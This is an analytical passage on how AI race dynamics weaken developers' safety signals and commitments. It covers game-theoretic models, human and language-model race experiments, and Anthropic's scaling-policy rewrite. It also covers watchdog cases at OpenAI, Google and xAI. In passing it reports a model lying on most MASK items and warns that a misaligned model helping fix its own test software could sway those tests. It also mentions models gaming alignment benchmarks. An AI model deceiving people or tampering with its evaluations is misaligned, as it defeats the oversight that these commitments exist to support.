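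Racing also changes what outsiders should conclude when a company does not delay. In the earlier version of the example, careful companies' costs of delaying are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and careless companies' between 8 and 20. Without a race and with a benefit of 10, every careful company delays, so any company that doesn't must be careless. If racing adds 8 to every cost, only a quarter of careful companies delay, and no careless ones do. A delay then proves that a company is careful, but the absence of one lowers the probability that it is careful only from 50% to 43%.

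A larger reward for seeming safe does more damage to the signal itself because, as the earlier example showed, it leads more of the careless companies to delay along with the careful ones. General statements about valuing safety were weaker signals to begin with, because any company could make them without giving anything up. Racing does the most harm to the value of acts that used to require enough sacrifice to distinguish companies.

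### When careful developers keep racing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce a model of why companies with such preferences might race anyway.

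In the model, two companies keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. A company earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, but a company that stops can keep earning from what it has already built. When the risk is high enough compared with the profit from further progress, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does.

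If each company can see at once that the other has stopped, and both know that they are dealing with a rational rival, they stop before the risk passes a certain point. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each suspects the other might be a type that never stops. They find three outcomes in a simplified version of the model:

- with little trust, the companies always race until disaster strikes;
- with moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other;
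- with a lot of trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

When trust is low, a company willing to stop alongside its rival behaves the same as one that would never stop. Outsiders see both racing and cannot tell them apart, even if both promise to pause when others do.

Better monitoring doesn't always help, because when companies learn of a rival's decision sooner, each has more reason to wait for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, this can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, until monitoring becomes fast enough to make stopping safe again. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the model that a slowdown would require both openness about AI development and tools to verify what companies disclose.

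This emphasis on openness seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other over time. In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that companies struggle more to keep to a safe pace if they can hide new capabilities until release. Publishing capabilities may therefore be useful when companies can coordinate and dangerous otherwise.

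### People and language models in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Players could see each other's past choices.

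The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

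Two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 units in the group with the lowest maximum risk, 27 in the middle group and 7 in the riskiest. Both players were therefore far better off choosing Safe in the two riskier groups. However, a player needed only one Unsafe choice to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and even in the riskiest group that choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

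The analysis covered 338 players in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

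The main findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran afterwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one analysis. But the link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was significant only when the analysis took account of players' first choices (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 otherwise).

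The experiment cannot show how much competition itself increased risk-taking, because every player had a rival. It does offer some support for the idea that conduct in a race is weak evidence of character. A player's attitude to risk did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe, while the rival's last move probably did. But first-round choices modestly predicted later behaviour, so early conduct had some value as evidence. Real companies have far more at stake than £2, and they must also consider regulators, customers and several competitors.

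Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for the seven models they were compared with ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%. People's choices varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. The rival's last move best predicted people's choices and Claude Sonnet 5's, but other models' choices depended more on the risk level or their position in the race.

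Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players. These results are exploratory and provide little evidence of how companies would behave. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

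### A good record when the stakes rise

Racing can also make an honest record a worse guide to a company's future behavior. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 how a reputation can keep a company honest when customers cannot check quality before they buy. Cheating brings a quick gain but loses customers who would have paid for the company's good name, so the company stays honest only while the future profit from its reputation exceeds that gain.

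Suppose a company's reputation earns it a profit of 1 in each period, and there is a 0.9 chance after each period that the business continues. Its expected future profit is:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

The prospect of losing 9 deters the company from cutting a corner that would gain it 5, but not one that would gain it 20. If all past temptations were worth 5 or less, a company that cared only about profit and a company with firm principles would both have spotless records, so the likelihood ratio of such a record is 1, however long it is. The two companies behave differently only when a temptation exceeds 9, and a race can create such a temptation by making a few weeks' lead worth 20.

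A race can also shorten the time a company expects to benefit from its reputation. If the chance of continuing falls to 0.8 because a rival may take over the market, the reputation is worth only 4, which is too little to deter a lapse that gains 5. Similarly, if customers find out about only half of a company's lapses, the expected loss falls from 9 to 4.5, which is also too little.

Growth has the opposite effect. If the company's reputation grew to earn it 3 per period, the future profit would be 27, enough to deter a gain of 20. A developer that expects decades of high profits from cautious business customers therefore has a strong reason to protect its reputation. Outsiders predicting its conduct should compare the size of the next temptation with the value of that future business, and give most weight to what the developer did the last time it faced similar pressure.

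### Warnings that rivals distrust

Competition can make a lab's warnings of danger less believable, as well as its assurances of safety. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, considers two AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. The other lab may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the danger, because a lab could gain by frightening its rival into slowing down.

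Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger. An honest lab would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the rival's belief to 69%. If the rival thinks the lab would warn half the time when there was no danger, the ratio falls to 1.8, and the same warning raises its belief to only 31%. The rival's suspicion weakens the warning even if the lab is completely honest.

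The paper's two main results are that labs afraid of falling behind in the race wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even compelling warnings may not lead to joint action, and that a lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. Critics were similarly suspicious of Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development.

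*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would probably change little by itself, even though a real accident would be harder to dismiss as exaggeration and many people expect one to make developers more cautious. If finishing second is worth almost nothing, a developer that has become more worried still has the same reason to finish first. One that believes it is safer than its rivals may even speed up to keep them from winning. In this model, an accident slows the race only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for damage or share the winner's profits.

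### The case for a race to the top

Some people hope that competition will instead produce a "race to the top", in which developers try to outdo each other on safety. Product markets often work this way. If customers know how safe products are, they avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without working brakes, which few people would pay much for. A company that sells an unsafe product may also lose its reputation, face lawsuits or attract tougher regulation.

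Several groups could reward safety in the AI industry:

- Business customers want models that follow instructions and keep data private, and they can switch to a competitor after an incident.
- Insurers could charge careful developers less, or refuse to cover careless ones.
- Employees can refuse to work on dangerous projects or leave, which is a serious threat when skilled researchers are scarce.
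- Courts can make a developer pay for the harm it causes.

Askell and colleagues accept that these incentives exist but think they are weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers cannot easily judge a model's safety, and many of the people an AI system harms will not be its customers, so they cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer or its insurer could pay. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so even a perfect court system would give it too little reason to be careful. If AI advanced suddenly, customers and courts might not react in time.

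Insurers would also struggle to price coverage because general-purpose AI has no agreed measure of use comparable to a driverless taxi's mileage, so they may have to charge careful and careless developers similar premiums.

The evidence that AI customers pay for safety is mostly indirect. Anthropic stresses safety when selling to businesses, which suggests that it expects some of them to care. Clark reports that the start-up Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test its Inkling model before releasing the weights publicly, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests to study the worst case. A company that placed no value on safety would not do this much, but neither example shows that a customer paid more or chose one developer over another because of safety. The Pentagon, meanwhile, punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. Better evidence would be a price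 difference between otherwise similar models, or customers leaving a developer after an incident for one with a better record.

Even without such rewards, developers may be careful if they expect others to be. Askell and colleagues describe a choice between cooperating, which means developing AI responsibly while still competing on everything else, and defecting. Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. A company does better by cooperating if:

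p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival both cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 8 if it defects alone and 4 if both defect. The company should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to do the same. If racing raises the payoff from defecting alone to 12, the company should defect however likely its rival is to cooperate. If lawsuits and lost customers reduce that payoff to 5, a 45% chance that the rival will cooperate is enough.

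The inequality gives five conditions that favour cooperation. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's summary of the paper.

| Condition | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects others to cooperate (high p) | Companies publish what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation pays well (high a) | Staff from different companies meet to exchange ways of managing fraud and risk |
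| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little (high b) | The EU required lead-free solder in electronics, so manufacturers that complied lost little if others did not |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains little (low c) | A maker of non-standard USB connectors would find that they did not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is costly for everyone (low d) | The US nuclear industry created its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident |

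The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's body, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the government's nuclear regulator can monitor the institute's work and impose meaningful penalties. Companies that compete repeatedly also have more chance to build trust than they would in a one-off choice, because each can reward or punish what the other did last time.

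A severe enough shared danger might make developers slow down out of self-interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and companies face a growing risk of disaster when their capabilities run ahead of it. If the risk is low, they race forever, but if the risk, the pace of safety research and current profits are all high, they keep to a safe pace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes instead that a greater threat can intensify the race. Much of the disagreement is about what a company keeps if it doesn't win. A company that earns good profits from its existing models has something to lose in a disaster, while one that expects the winner to wipe it out has little reason to hold back.

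Developers may also copy each other's safeguards. The first company to adopt a precaution pays to design it and to find out whether customers will tolerate it, so the next can adopt it more cheaply. Disclosure appeared to spread the same way in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic searched its test records for intrusions two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. But companies don't always follow each other's example, and Google stayed silent about its own case.

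If developers succeed in copying each other's safeguards, AI becomes safer but safety claims become less informative, because a safeguard that every developer has adopted can hide differences in how careful they are, as a shared pledge can. A developer that wanted to show it was more careful than the rest would have to do something they had not yet copied, such as letting outside testers publish their findings without its approval.

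## Safety commitments changed or stretched under competition

Developers make their most detailed promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Such promises are easy to keep while models are far from dangerous, but much harder when a model nears a threshold and a rival is close behind, as happened to several developers in 2025 and 2026.

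### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would add a stricter set of safeguards, and it would pause training and release if it could not put them in place in time. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and persuade governments to act as models reached the capability thresholds.

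Anthropic presented the policy as a firm promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

But the policy also had a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" that would almost never arise, such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the clause in the policy's second version, in October 2024, so that a single careless rival could trigger it. The new version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it promised to press the US government for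 regulation.

Anthropic also made smaller changes, which it records in a public log (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. On May 14, 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. This may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made the change because of this argument or to meet its release deadline.

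Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company described a collective action problem in which the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

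The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections in any case. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, which was part of its own plans under the old policy, is now only a recommendation for the industry. An appendix then describes three situations in which competitors' conduct would affect Anthropic's own:

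- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

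The promises to delay don't cover the case that the theory of racing suggests is most dangerous, such as when three companies are level and one of them is careless. Anthropic would not be in the lead and its rivals would not all be careful, so neither promise would apply. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up, but it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

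In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its reasons for continuing. The reports also cover internal models that Anthropic judges to add significant risk. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable, and report whether it meets them.

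Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In Version 3.1, released in April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still has the appendix on competitors.

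Anthropic has met some of its Roadmap goals. By April it had launched the unconventional security research projects it had planned, which is easier than finishing them. It had also promised something harder, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, and had expressed only moderate confidence in success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this work on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early. This is better evidence than a promise, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

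### Thresholds and the pressure not to cross them

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, thought the old thresholds had done harm. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors kept building. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

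A simple calculation shows how the pressure could affect even an honest company. Let q be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, given the test results. Let H be the harm the company expects if it misses a real crossing, and D the cost of declaring one. The company should declare a crossing if:

q × H > D, which means q > D ÷ H

Outsiders learn less from a company's finding that a model is safe when the company has promised a costlier response to a crossing. Suppose H is 10. If declaring a crossing only requires extra monitoring, at a cost of 1, the company should declare one whenever the chance of a crossing is above 10%. If it requires a long pause, at a cost of 8, the company should wait until the chance is above 80%. When the company says a model has not crossed the threshold, an outsider can infer that it puts the chance at 10% or less in the first case, but only that it puts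 the chance at 80% or less in the second.

Competitive pressure matters most when safety tests give unclear results, which Anthropic says happens often. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

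Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, a model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a more demanding one, which was AI that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year.

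In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met this higher threshold, a change that Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced through successive versions of the company's share prospectus. On November 2 Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on November 10 it said that it had, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a system card dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. Under the policy, the declaration calls for more security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work and further alignment tests, but no pause.

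If Karnofsky's account is right, we would expect an earlier declaration once declaring became less burdensome. But Anthropic's models had also improved, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to warn investors of risks. Some investors may even like that a company's AI is speeding up its own research. We can't tell these explanations apart from one declaration.

A dispute over the preceding months suggests that measurement remained difficult after the pause was removed. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that would meet the threshold. Zinner reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the unredacted version of the report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15,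 although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The new policy may also shift the pressure to how Anthropic assesses its competitors. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is clearly ahead or that its competitors are careful, so a company that wanted to continue would have a reason not to find such evidence.

### A broken promise or a more honest one

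In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, argued that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause, for example, could not get back the years spent there.

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, reacted badly at first but came to view the update more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it ever had to pause. It could keep the promise and invoke the competitor clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because they had already thought a real pause unlikely and would rather have an honest policy than one the company would not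 follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard then in use.

Their defence came with several reservations. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took a danger seriously, and admitting high risk in a report that justifies a release would not have the same effect. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without copying the new reports. Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. If the company believed that only regulation could solve a collective action problem, it should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

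Williams and Freund agree with Mowshowitz that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct people who believed it. They disagree mainly about how much that should count against a change that Williams and Freund think was right. The competitor clause is a weak defence, since it was in a footnote while the promise was at the front of the policy. Still, Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons before it reached the most demanding thresholds, which is better evidence about its candour than quietly ignoring the policy would have been. But the change shows that outsiders should treat a voluntary framework as a description of what a company intends now.

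In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including its strict biological filters, the delay of Claude Mythos Preview and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these decisions had been expensive, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. The two lists are compatible, because a company can make real sacrifices and also withdraw its promise to make a larger one.

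Anthropic's owners may influence what happens to its remaining promises. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but that the seven co-founders, acting together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more testing. Employees other than the founders now own valuable shares, so a delay could cost them money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, and investors showed no sign of minding the change.

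### Competitor clauses at other developers

Other companies besides Anthropic also made their safeguards depend on their rivals. By 2025, the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all included some form of comparison with other companies.

| Framework | What could justify weaker safeguards | Limits on relaxing them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
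| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | No detailed procedure; Google treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | People could already cause the same harm without Meta's model | Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack |

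OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because the company has to announce when it uses it. Google would not have to make a comparable announcement if it decided not to adopt a safeguard. Meta's test could have much the same effect as these clauses, although it does not mention competitors' safeguards. If a rival had already released a model that could help with an attack, Meta's model would no longer be the only thing making the attack possible.

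Together, these clauses could let one careless developer lower standards at other companies. If two companies have safeguards rated 10 and a third enters with a 4, a clause like OpenAI's would let the first company drop to 5 and still be more protective than the newcomer. The second could then cite both to justify lowering its own safeguards. OpenAI's requirement not to raise the overall risk may prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement. OpenAI said after the Hugging Face breach that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may change.

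### The Midas Project's four cases

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, claims that developers repeatedly compromise on safety commitments that conflict with a launch. Gallagher's article for the group describes cases at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards for models with that classification in case they pursued harmful goals of their own. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the measures it had taken might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also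 work independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

Both sides therefore agree on the classification and the missing safeguards, and dispute only what the rule means. OpenAI's reading is hard to apply in practice because it makes the rule depend on whether a model can work independently for long periods, which the company said it had no robust way to evaluate. Even if OpenAI always meant the rule that way, readers of the framework could not have known.

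**Google's updated Deep Think.** On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said it had also run further safety evaluations, and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

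A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean that users had access to it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The dates and scores are public, but the model's identity is an inference. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also exaggerates the change, because the previous version of Deep Think had already scored about 45%. Still, an increase from 45% to 84.6% is hard to call immaterial. If Google did run further tests, its failing was not publishing them, which is less serious than not testing, but outsiders can't tell which happened.

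The case against xAI requires the least interpretation. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models make statements they have reason to believe are false. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI may have intended an exception for specialised models, but making one a week after publishing the limit suggests that the limit had little influence on the launch.

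xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time and so fell just within the limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move the result by about 1.6 percentage points, so the score is barely distinguishable from a fail. As with other alignment benchmarks, training may also have taught the model to game the test.

Anthropic supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. The framework has legal force, but Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the policy, with categories of risk and no binding safeguards.

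Gallagher does not report a reply from Anthropic, but the company explains its approach in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wants the policy to focus on the most important measures against catastrophic risk rather than cover every legal obligation, and it notes that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently. This is a reasonable argument for having two documents, but not for putting weaker promises in the legally binding one. An obvious reason for doing that is to avoid liability. Gallagher considers this the most important of the four cases because existing law cannot address it, though she says it is not the worst.

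### California's duty to follow a framework

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

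These rules address breaches like the one alleged against OpenAI. They do much less about weak promises, because the developer writes the framework and can replace a promise it no longer wants to keep and give a reason. Anthropic could still have removed its pause commitment in this way if the commitment had been in its legal framework.

Gallagher, writing in the law's first year, found that nobody was making companies follow their own rules. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under the law, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year at the time, so it would have taken in that amount in about 26 minutes. The Midas Project has argued that OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI has said it is confident it complied.

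Penalising companies for breaking their promises may also discourage them from making any. Suppose a developer makes 20 precise promises and has a 95% chance of keeping each one in a given year. Its chance of breaking at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A developer that makes only three promises, and is equally likely to keep each one, has a 14% chance. The more ambitious company is more likely to face an investigation, even though it is just as dependable. Minimum standards would reduce this difference, because every developer would have to make the same basic promises. Gallagher suggests following accounting, where an independent body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body.

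### Shorter testing

A developer can keep the wording of a promise to test its models while spending less time on the tests. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its models, after previously allowing months. One person who tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

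Automation can partly make up for shorter testing. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a certain fault and are equally likely to find it on any day. A week of testing has an 11% chance of finding it, while six months has a 95% chance. If automation made each day as useful as ten, a week would have a 69% chance. Automation would help less with faults that nobody had thought to write a test for, which are often the ones that take people months to find.

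Developers and evaluators have described some of the pressure themselves. METR had about three weeks of access to OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and cautioned that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to help fix the software used to test it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence the tests.

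This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed sources, and three weeks for an outside evaluator is not comparable with six months for a whole testing programme. More time between tests also doesn't always mean less care, since Anthropic's longer interval may have produced better evaluations. Outsiders would learn more if every system card gave the start and end dates of testing, the number of people involved and whether they had the final version of the model.

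### Competition, better knowledge or badly designed rules

Developers may have changed their promises because of competition, because they learned more about the risks, or because the rules were badly designed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, blamed competition in an interview with *TIME*, saying the company could not make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such commitments once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate expensive restraint. A prediction deserves more weight than an explanation given afterwards, but theirs would also fit a company that dropped an inconvenient rule because it was useless.

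Some of the changes do look like the result of learning. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and that fixed thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. It had also planned for levels of protection that nobody knew how to achieve. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

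Flawed rules and competition are overlapping explanations here. Requiring a safeguard that isn't yet possible creates a crisis only if the company is unwilling to wait for it, and a developer without rivals could have stopped until the security existed. Much of what Anthropic now regards as bad design was therefore a failure to allow for competition.

The direction of the changes can help distinguish learning from competitive pressure. A company that is learning should tighten some rules and loosen others, while competitive pressure should mostly loosen the expensive ones. Anthropic now publishes much more and has given its trust more power over outside reviews, but it has also dropped its pause commitment and narrowed its security standard. The measures it added are mostly cheaper than the ones it dropped or narrowed, which fits the competitive explanation better, although a company that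 had learned which measures were worth the expense might make similar choices.

If companies tend to relax rules shortly before a launch that would break them, outsiders should suspect that the launch prompted the change. Similarly, if developers are under pressure to stay within their thresholds, more test results should fall just inside the limits than just outside. Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49% and the factor of 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic were both just inside, but two results are far too few to establish a pattern. Dated internal drafts would be better evidence, because they would show whether a change began with the people who run the tests or with those who set the launch dates.

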